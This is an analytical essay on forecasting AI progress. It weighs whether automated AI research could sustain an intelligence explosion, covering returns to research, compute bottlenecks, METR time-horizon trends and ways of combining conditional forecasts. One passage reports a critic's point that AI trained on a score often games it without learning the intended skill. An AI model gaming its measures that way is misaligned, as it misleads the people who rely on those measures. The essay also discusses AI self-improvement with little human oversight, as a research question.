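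Amdahl's law is less of an obstacle if the AI is also faster. Patel says that current AI works at about ten times human speed. Faster workers shorten the part of the work that has to happen in sequence, which extra workers can't do. If that part were all thinking, the limit in the example would rise from 10 to 100. If half of it were waiting for experiments to finish, the limit would be about 18. The law therefore counts strongly against an explosion driven by the number of agents alone, but only moderately against one driven by faster and better agents. The share of the work spent waiting for experiments depends on how much compute is available to run them.

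The remaining friction Lambert describes is political. People decide who gets the chips, and a company that needs some of them to earn revenue is unlikely to give AI models billions of dollars' worth for their own experiments. He doesn't consider this friction substantial, and it could shrink quickly if the experiments that AI proposed kept producing useful results.

Friction slows a loop but does not necessarily make it fade. A loop with a strength of 1.5 that loses 30% of every gain still has a strength of 1.05, which is enough for slow runaway growth. Lambert's argument requires the losses to grow, and he does say that more computing power and more agents bring more loss and repetition. His evidence is mostly experience of building models with people in charge, which is valuable but may be a poor guide to a company where AI does the coordinating. His prediction of linear progress also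 depends on what is measured, because a straight line on a capability index can represent exponential growth in effective compute.

### Agents with an open question

Experimenters can test whether AI can do the less narrow kind of research. According to the August article *AI’s recursive self-improvement might not come so quickly after all* (2026), the AI industry's boldest promise is that AI will soon improve itself with hardly any human oversight. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested that promise, and Salvaggio used the experiment to argue that the loop may not start. The experiment's researchers came from institutions including Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Buntz (2026) in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

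The researchers wanted to avoid two weaknesses of earlier tests. Some had given agents narrow tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out open-ended research. Others had sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, where overworked reviewers give erratic verdicts. In the new method, called shadow evaluation, people who have written an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at its central question. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders know the problem better than outside reviewers would.

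They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The authors unambiguously rejected both of the resulting papers. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same way.

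Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time, and testing a second model on the same papers doesn't increase the number of questions. The graders presumably knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents fell well short, and lack of time is a weak explanation. At ten times human speed, six days of continuous work would equal about 36 working weeks. Salvaggio described the agents sticking with approaches that had plainly failed, a habit that would waste a longer run too.

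The split between engineering and research fits Lambert's account well, but it is harder to say how long the split will last. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2026 that self-improving systems did not exist yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". An experiment on the agents of mid-2026 is compatible with both claims.

### Patel's answers to his critics

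Patel thinks AI can make a great deal of progress without this kind of open-ended research, by improving whatever it can measure. After his November essay, a critic named Cindy Wu replied that someone first has to define the measure. An AI trained to raise a score often finds ways to do so without acquiring the skill the score was meant to measure. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into scores that AI can't game.

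Patel answers that some measures are hard to separate from intelligence. Besides predicting unseen text and learning unfamiliar video games, he suggests counting the open mathematical problems an AI can solve, or testing whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that methods developed for a narrow purpose tend to be useful for other things. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models first worked on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and are now useful in many other fields.

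These examples were picked in hindsight because they succeeded. Many other methods that raised translation scores in 2017 didn't help with anything else. An automated researcher that improves one score will find both kinds of method and then has to tell them apart. It can do this by trying each method on other measures, so Patel's answer holds up, but every trial uses chips. The objection then becomes about how many experiments the research needs rather than whether AI can do it at all.

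The disagreement with Lambert is sharper, because Patel trusts test loss more than any other measure and Lambert singles it out as misleading. The history of language models mostly favours Patel, since models with lower loss have generally been better at a wide range of tasks. But people did a lot of work after pre-training to make those models useful, and Lambert argues that this work is the hard part to automate.

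Another reader, Jim, told Patel that he uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel largely agrees, and says he has argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But the loop requires AI to be good at only one job, so disappointing results in ordinary offices are weak evidence against it.

But none of these replies addresses diminishing returns. Naam could agree that the loop will start if AI can do the research, and still expect it to fade. Patel's earlier argument that AI research is full of undiscovered combinations of known ideas is a better answer to Naam. If Patel is right, returns would stay high for some time after automation, though nobody knows how many such combinations there are.

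### What the sceptics expect instead

The alternative forecasts still involve large changes. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but without a sudden explosion to superintelligence any time soon. Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years and thinks AI could become a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, although top AI researchers would keep their jobs for a good while. Smith calls himself agnostic about the explosion, but writes in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is one.

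If Naam is right, forecasters should most reduce their probability of an explosion after AI research has been automated, such as the loop Erdil described, which produces ten years of progress in six months. They should also lower the chance that superintelligence follows within a year or two of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and therefore the chance of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, since hardly anyone expects it that soon without the loop. They should move the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher only a little later, because the loop gives AI companies some help in reaching it.

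Lambert's first friction and the shadow evaluations make it less likely that AI will run a whole research programme by 2027 or 2028, which also pushes back the expected date of whatever depends on it. They give little reason to doubt that AI will automate most coding, since the agents in the experiment did the coding without help.

The probability of superintelligence by 2040 should fall much less, provided that AI companies can keep increasing their spending. Naam argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and a loop as weak as he describes could make up for only a little of any shortfall in chips or money. If investment in AI stopped growing, someone who accepts his argument should therefore lower that probability more than other forecasters would.

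## How much a forecast changes if the loop fails

Doubt about the self-improvement loop should change a forecast only as much as the forecast depends on the loop. Smith's prediction of godlike AI by 2040 hardly depends on it. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he writes that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be far beyond people in most or all of them. On this view, ordinary progress brings transformative AI even if the loop fails, and the loop mainly affects how fast takeoff happens.

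This fits Williams's distinction between the direction of AI progress, which the best sceptical arguments don't dispute, and its speed and scale. But the direction alone is compatible with transformative AI arriving in 2030 or in 2090. Smith gives a year but no calculation to support it. To work out how much the loop matters, we need a forecast of what would happen without it.

### A model with a very weak loop

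In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published something close to such a forecast. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes his model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the original. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives late 2032 as the median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times what it was at the start.

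Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, the parameter that controls how sharply the time-horizon curve bends can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and starts from an estimate that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026.

Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *C* computing power, *S* software efficiency and *f* the share of research tasks that AI can do. Research output is

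*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*,

and software improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1 − *β*).

Here *α* measures how much extra labour helps, *ζ* how much extra computing power helps, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. As *C* and *S* grow, *f* follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

In Kwa's model, AI progress feeds back into research only through the term 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each researcher's time goes twice as far when AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times as far when it can do 99%. But extra labour brings steeply diminishing returns, so the model raises labour to a power *α* of only about 0.1 to 0.35. Automating 99% of research tasks therefore multiplies research output by 100^*α*, or about 1.6 to 5. The model leaves out full automation,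 research taste as a separate skill, and any growth in capability that is faster than exponential.

In the central run, which sets every parameter to the middle of its range, the equations give 99% automation in early 2033, close to Kwa's median. If the loop went no further and AI's help to research stayed at its January 2026 level, that date would come about nine months later, in late 2033. By 2035, research output in the central run has grown about 600-fold. More computing power accounts for a factor of over 100, automation for about 3 and a larger staff for a little under 2.

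This loop is about as weak as Naam thinks the real one is. Once automation is nearly complete in the central run, each unit of software progress produces roughly 0.1 further units through automation, which is the bottom of the range that Naam's estimate implies. A reader could therefore accept both Naam's estimate and Kwa's date.

Progress can also slow while research output rises enormously. In the central run, software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year by 2035, half its growth factor in 2026, because ideas have become much harder to find. Even so, most of Kwa's simulations end with AI between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient as at the start, and he calls the outcome clearly transformative.

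That last judgement goes beyond the model, which covers the automation of AI research but not its effect on the economy. As Tadepalli suggests, a company could automate 99% of its own research with AI that was still poor at most other jobs. Kwa says the parameter ranges are educated guesses, and the whole exercise took about 15 hours. He could not usefully test the model against the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

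The date doesn't change much if only one parameter is set pessimistically. Setting *β* at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. The date passes 2036 only if diminishing returns are steep and automation is slow. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress, or unless growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 and companies find no new ways to turn spending into better AI.

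### Extending the time-horizon trend

A simpler way to forecast without the loop is to extend a trend, usually the one that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on most of 170 software and research tasks, which ranged from a few seconds to many hours, and had AI models attempt them too. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

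The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress has since been faster than that trend. METR published its latest update in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At the new pace, models would reach tasks of a working month, two doublings away, in mid-2027 and tasks of a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. At the old pace, they would reach them in early 2028 and early 2030.

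Forecasters who trusted the older trend have been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the outcome was near the top of her range.

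The horizons are hard to measure. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That shift in the starting point would change a forecast's date by only about four months at the new pace, whereas an error in the doubling time would affect every doubling.

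The choice of task matters much more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from general benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026) puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical internal work at only a factor of 2 or 3. It estimates that horizons on large, easy-to-check software projects are about 20 times as long as those on METR's tasks, because an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails them.

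Even if Naam's larger figure is right, a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would delay a given horizon by a year and a half at the new pace or three years at the old one. His stronger objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If real work has a longer doubling time, the delay gets larger with every doubling. This kind of evidence should change a trend forecast most, although here it covers only four months at one company.

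The trend also hardly covers some kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend is good evidence that AI will soon do very long tasks with checkable results, but weaker evidence about AI that can choose what to work on.

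The faster doubling time measured in 2025 and 2026 may already include some self-improvement, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. The same may be true of an extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues, who extended the rising share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic. They got a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027 without assuming any further speed-up, so their date applies if the loop gets no stronger. The old seven-month doubling time is a safer basis for forecasting what happens if the loop contributes almost nothing.

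### The chips behind the trend

Trends of this kind have held while companies bought exponentially more computing power, and they may not hold if that growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown would matter.

They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, and improvements get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate *g*, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing at (*λ*/*β*) × *g*, where *λ* measures the gain from more experiments and *β* the rising difficulty. If training compute also grows at *g*, effective compute grows at (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*. The horizon has grown at a steady rate while compute has, which suggests that it rises as a fixed power, *γ*, of effective compute.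 Its growth rate is then

*γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*.

The factors multiplying *g* are constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too. Algorithmic progress can't make up the difference because it also slows down.

Whitfill and his coauthors applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. The forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date was seven years later than the simple trend implied. The delay is longer at 80% because AI is further from reaching a one-month horizon at that success rate, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

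To test the theory, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. Horizons rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, with some levelling off among the largest models. They don't consider this result decisive. They also assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so more or better researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. This assumption rules out a software-driven explosion, which is a serious limitation in a general forecast but appropriate for a forecast without the loop.

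The specific dates are already outdated. With horizons at a working week in late 2026, AI should reach one month before a 2028 slowdown has much effect. The proportional link between horizons and compute also looks weaker than it did. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, says horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025 without computing costs rising faster than before, probably because companies had learned to use reinforcement learning. The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which METR's November figures don't yet show. But it also warns that scaling at the present rate beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, a problem that a lucky discovery doesn't remove.

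Kwa's model already assumes that growth in computing power slows moderately, from 2.6-fold a year until 2029 to about twofold, then gradually less. If computing power instead stayed flat from 2029, the central run would not reach 99% automation until the 2070s. That is a delay of about four decades, compared with nine months if the loop fails.

Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect AI to improve very quickly, and they could become less willing to pay if the loop visibly disappoints. A forecast for a world without the loop should therefore include some chance that spending stalls.

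### Combining the two forecasts

With one forecast for a world where the loop works and another for a world where it doesn't, a reader can turn a doubt into a revised date. The probability of transformative AI by a given date is

P(by date) = P(loop) × P(by date if loop) + P(no loop) × P(by date if no loop).

"Loop" needs a precise definition. For example, it could mean that, before 2045, automated research makes as much progress in under two years as would take ten years at the 2026 pace. Estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, can then help estimate P(loop), the probability that this happens.

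Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 85% by 2035 and 95% by 2045 if the loop works. If it fails, the chances are 10%, 35% and 65%. The forecaster also gives takeoff a 50% chance of lasting a year or less if the loop works, and 2% if it fails. The forecaster is initially 60% confident that the loop works, so the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35%, or 65%. After reading Naam, the forecaster cuts their confidence in the loop to 30%.

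| Belief in the loop | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Median | One-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 85% | 95% | 2030 | 50% |
| 60% | 34% | 65% | 83% | mid-2032 | 31% |
| 30% | 22% | 50% | 74% | 2035 | 16% |
| 0% | 10% | 35% | 65% | 2040 | 2% |

Halving the probability that the loop works moves the median forecast by about two and a half years. It also halves the chance of a very fast takeoff, because such a takeoff hardly ever happens without the loop. These figures illustrate the third view, that doubt about the loop lowers the chance of a sudden takeoff much more than the chance that AI will transform society by 2045.

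The change in any total equals the change in belief multiplied by the gap between the two conditional forecasts. For 2035 the gap is 50 percentage points, so a 30-point drop in belief lowers the total by 15 points. For 2045 the gap is 30 points, so the same drop lowers the total by 9 points.

The gap depends as much on the forecast without the loop as on the forecast with it. Someone who finds Kwa's model convincing might put the no-loop chance by 2035 at 75% instead of 35%. The same loss of confidence would then lower the total only from 81% to 78%, so the dispute about the loop would hardly affect the date. Someone who expects investment to collapse might put the no-loop chance at 10%, and the total would then fall from 55% to 33%. People who argue about whether the loop will work may therefore disagree more about what happens if it fails.

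A combined forecast should average probabilities rather than dates. In the example, the median is 2030 with the loop and 2040 without it. Weighting those years by 30% and 70% gives 2037, but the correct median is 2035. Averaging the two medians ignores that the distribution with the loop has most of its probability in a few early years.

### Weak loops and doubts counted twice

A loop that fades before causing an explosion can still speed up progress a lot, so it doesn't belong under "no loop", even though the formula has only two cases.

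A weak loop can be added as a third case. Suppose the forecaster who went from 60% to 30% splits the remaining 70% into 40% for a weak loop and 30% for almost none. Suppose also that with a weak loop, transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, and takeoff has a 5% chance of lasting a year or less. The overall chance of transformative AI by 2035 is then 60% rather than 50%, most of the way back to the original 65%. The chance of a one-year takeoff rises only from 16% to 18%. Leaving out weak loops therefore makes the forecast date too late but has little effect on the estimated chance of a sudden takeoff.

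Another mistake is to count the same doubt twice. Suppose a published model gives a 65% chance by 2035, based on a 60% chance that the loop works. A reader who gives the loop only a 30% chance might treat the 65% as the forecast with the loop, combine it with the 35% forecast without the loop, and calculate 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 35%, which is 44%. The correct answer is still 50%. The 65% already includes the modeller's 40% chance that the loop fails, and the reader has discounted for that failure again.

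A reader can avoid this by separating the model's simulations into those where the loop takes off and those where it doesn't, then changing the weight of each group. In Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model, research taste alone sustains an explosion in 38% of runs. A reader who thinks 20% is more reasonable can give those runs a total weight of 20% and the others 80%, leaving the dates within each group unchanged. Lifland's final forecast already allows for unknown mistakes, so a reader who adds a few years to it for that reason is also counting those mistakes twice.

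Optimists can make the same error in reverse. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a reason to raise P(loop). But a forecaster who also extends the recent 3.6-month doubling time and calls the result the no-loop forecast counts the same acceleration twice.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation gives only the probability of an outcome if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. Let *X* be the outcome and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

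P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

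Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters most for extreme estimates. Ord and colleagues note that it might change a moderately high probability only from 10% to 10.001%. But that assumes a flaw is very unlikely, which is not true of AI forecasts. They divide the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. The AI Futures Project has already found a mistake in its modelling (the missing training delays) and one in its calculations (the bug in its earlier model). A reader who gives a forecast a 90% chance of having an adequate theory, a 70% chance of an adequate model given that theory, and a 95% chance of correct arithmetic should give it only about a 60% chance of being sound.

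At that level of doubt, the correction is large for confident sceptics and confident believers alike. Suppose a sceptic calculates from diminishing returns that an intelligence explosion has a 1% chance. If there is a 20% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 30% chance of an explosion if it is, the overall probability is about 7%. Given Schneider-Joseph's objection to the capability scale, a 20% chance of a flaw looks modest. With the same chance of a flaw, a believer's estimate falls from 95% to 89% if an explosion has a 65% chance when the believer's argument fails. An estimate of 50% would hardly change.

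In both examples, finding a flaw in the argument is a reason to return to the view one would have held without it, not to adopt the opposite conclusion. For example, a mistake in Naam's calculation would not prove that an intelligence explosion will happen.

Ord and colleagues add that a second argument reduces the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. Kwa's model also puts automated research in the early 2030s, but it offers little independent support because he derived it from the AI Futures Model and took some of its parameter values from other timeline models. The agreement mainly shows that a simpler model gives a similar forecast. The time-horizon trend is more independent, since it comes from timing people and AI models on actual tasks. But it also relies on growth in computing power, and a halt to that growth would undermine all of these forecasts.

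## Whether the loop could sustain itself

The returns to research effort, *r*, are a natural starting point for estimating P(loop), the chance that automated research makes ten years of progress in under two years.

### The condition on r

Chan and colleagues derive the condition in a few lines. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, *E* the amount of research labour, *λ* the gain from extra labour and *β* the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Software then improves at the rate

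d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*, and

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*),

where *c* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises as the software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, which is the same as saying that *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

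A toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

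Chan and colleagues work through an example with *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, the averages of central estimates from three fields of AI research. This makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take

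4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure depends on the difference between *λ* and *β* as well as their ratio. A *λ* of 1.40 looks too high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which keeps *λ* at or below 1. Halving both *λ* and *β* leaves *r* at 1.39 but raises the figure from 17 months to 32.

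The starting pace also matters, because software that starts out improving quickly could have a very fast first year even with an *r* below 1. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although full automation would give a company far more researchers than it has now. Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that software initially doubles in a month. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would improve about 30-fold in ten months.

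### How likely r is to exceed 1

The averages in Chan and colleagues' example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* in the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals. The chance that *r* exceeds 1 depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, so the table shows the results for two common shapes.

| Field | 90% interval for *r* | Chance *r* exceeds 1, if normal | Chance *r* exceeds 1, if lognormal |
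|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | 84% | 74% |
| Another field of AI | 0.380 to 2.708 | 78% | 51% |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 96% | 97% |

A normal distribution is symmetric, so its median is the midpoint of the interval, while a lognormal distribution over the same interval has a longer upper tail and a lower median. For the widest interval, switching from normal to lognormal lowers the median from 1.54 to 1.01, and the loop's chance of sustaining itself drops from fairly high to about even.

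The lognormal is the more natural choice because *r*, a ratio of two positive numbers, can't be negative. It also fits better for vision and language models, where *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.26 and 1.89. The lognormal medians are 1.23 and 1.85, while the midpoints are 1.41 and 2.14. In the remaining field, the lognormal is probably too pessimistic because none of the central estimates is below 1.2, so the chance there is likely between 51% and 78%.

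Averaging the three fields gives a 74% chance with lognormal distributions and 86% with normal ones. Language models are closest to what AI companies now build, which is a reason to lean towards the higher figure. But Erdil and two co-authors estimated *r* at only 0.83 for computer chess, and Lifland's median inputs imply 0.79.

These percentages account for statistical noise but not for mistakes in what the estimates measure. The most worrying possibility, for a loop that has to run on existing chips, is that some of the gains Ho and Whitfill credit to better ideas may have depended on the rapid growth in computing power throughout the period. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If past gains did depend on growing computing power, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

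Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to take advantage of them. They add that the historical pattern might mislead, since researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips each year. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

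Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that AI systems use. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant researcher.

The way labour was measured could bias *r* in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published in each field, which misses those in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. They also measured training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of inference, the running of a trained model. Nobody knows whether research effort improves the two equally.

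### Whether experiments hold research back

An *r* above 1 would not be enough if AI researchers had to wait for computers to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute. This elasticity is *σ* if companies use *σ*% more compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and extra thought can largely make up for missing experiments. They are complements if *σ* is below 1, and a shortage of either then holds back the whole project.

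If compute and researchers are complements, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and both inputs equally important at the start, a million times as many researchers using the same compute would only about double research effort. The loop could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider fairly implausible.

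They estimated the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Their data cover headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and computing power, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they measured experimental compute as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

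The two results point in opposite directions because one uses the price of raw compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near the scale of the largest training runs. In both versions, companies spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on wages and a growing share on compute. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, so the growing share implies that companies were using compute to replace labor. But the largest training runs grew so fast that experiments near their scale became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't do without them.

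The dispute is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better algorithms don't help, because they make compute go further for experiments and for the final model in the same proportion. Researchers could avoid the limit by learning from smaller experiments. If they could learn just as much from a test at a thousandth of full size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. A single such improvement would only postpone the limit, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but nobody has shown how far they can extrapolate.

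Neither estimate can settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, but the second estimate is meant to show how companies trade those experiments off against staff. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate uses better data, but it didn't hold up when they added training compute to the calculation, as it should have done.

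### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, whose model lies behind Naam's chart, try to avoid these details by measuring the loop as a whole. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1.

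The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The gain from better algorithms is estimated at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index therefore has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

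The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold uplift would be a gain of only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold uplift over the same 16 points.

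A gain of 9% against a threshold of 15% gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, well above the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times. The productivity figure could easily account for the difference. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the same calculation with those numbers gives a strength of 0.14 to 0.28.

The assumed rate of efficiency growth matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would cut the threshold to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would already exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but outsiders don't know how large that share is. The calculation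 is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for showing that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

The gain per point has probably been rising as well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent gain per point could therefore be much closer to the threshold than the average over 16 points.

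Crossing the threshold might also produce only a "growth spurt". If AI could improve only one of two equally costly training steps, the total cost could never fall by more than half, as in Amdahl's law. Some methods also have little room left to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as efficient. An *r* above 1 for the easiest kinds of research could therefore fall below 1 once AI had used up the easy gains.

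### Efficiency and capability

The standard equation also assumes that quantity can replace quality. To illustrate the problem, Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If researchers differ only in how much they produce, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Research requires every task to be done, so the slower kind of progress limits the overall speed. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its tasks quickly, but research would still have to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improved, the company would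 have to spread the same compute over more tasks.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's pooled estimate puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by that of the second gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

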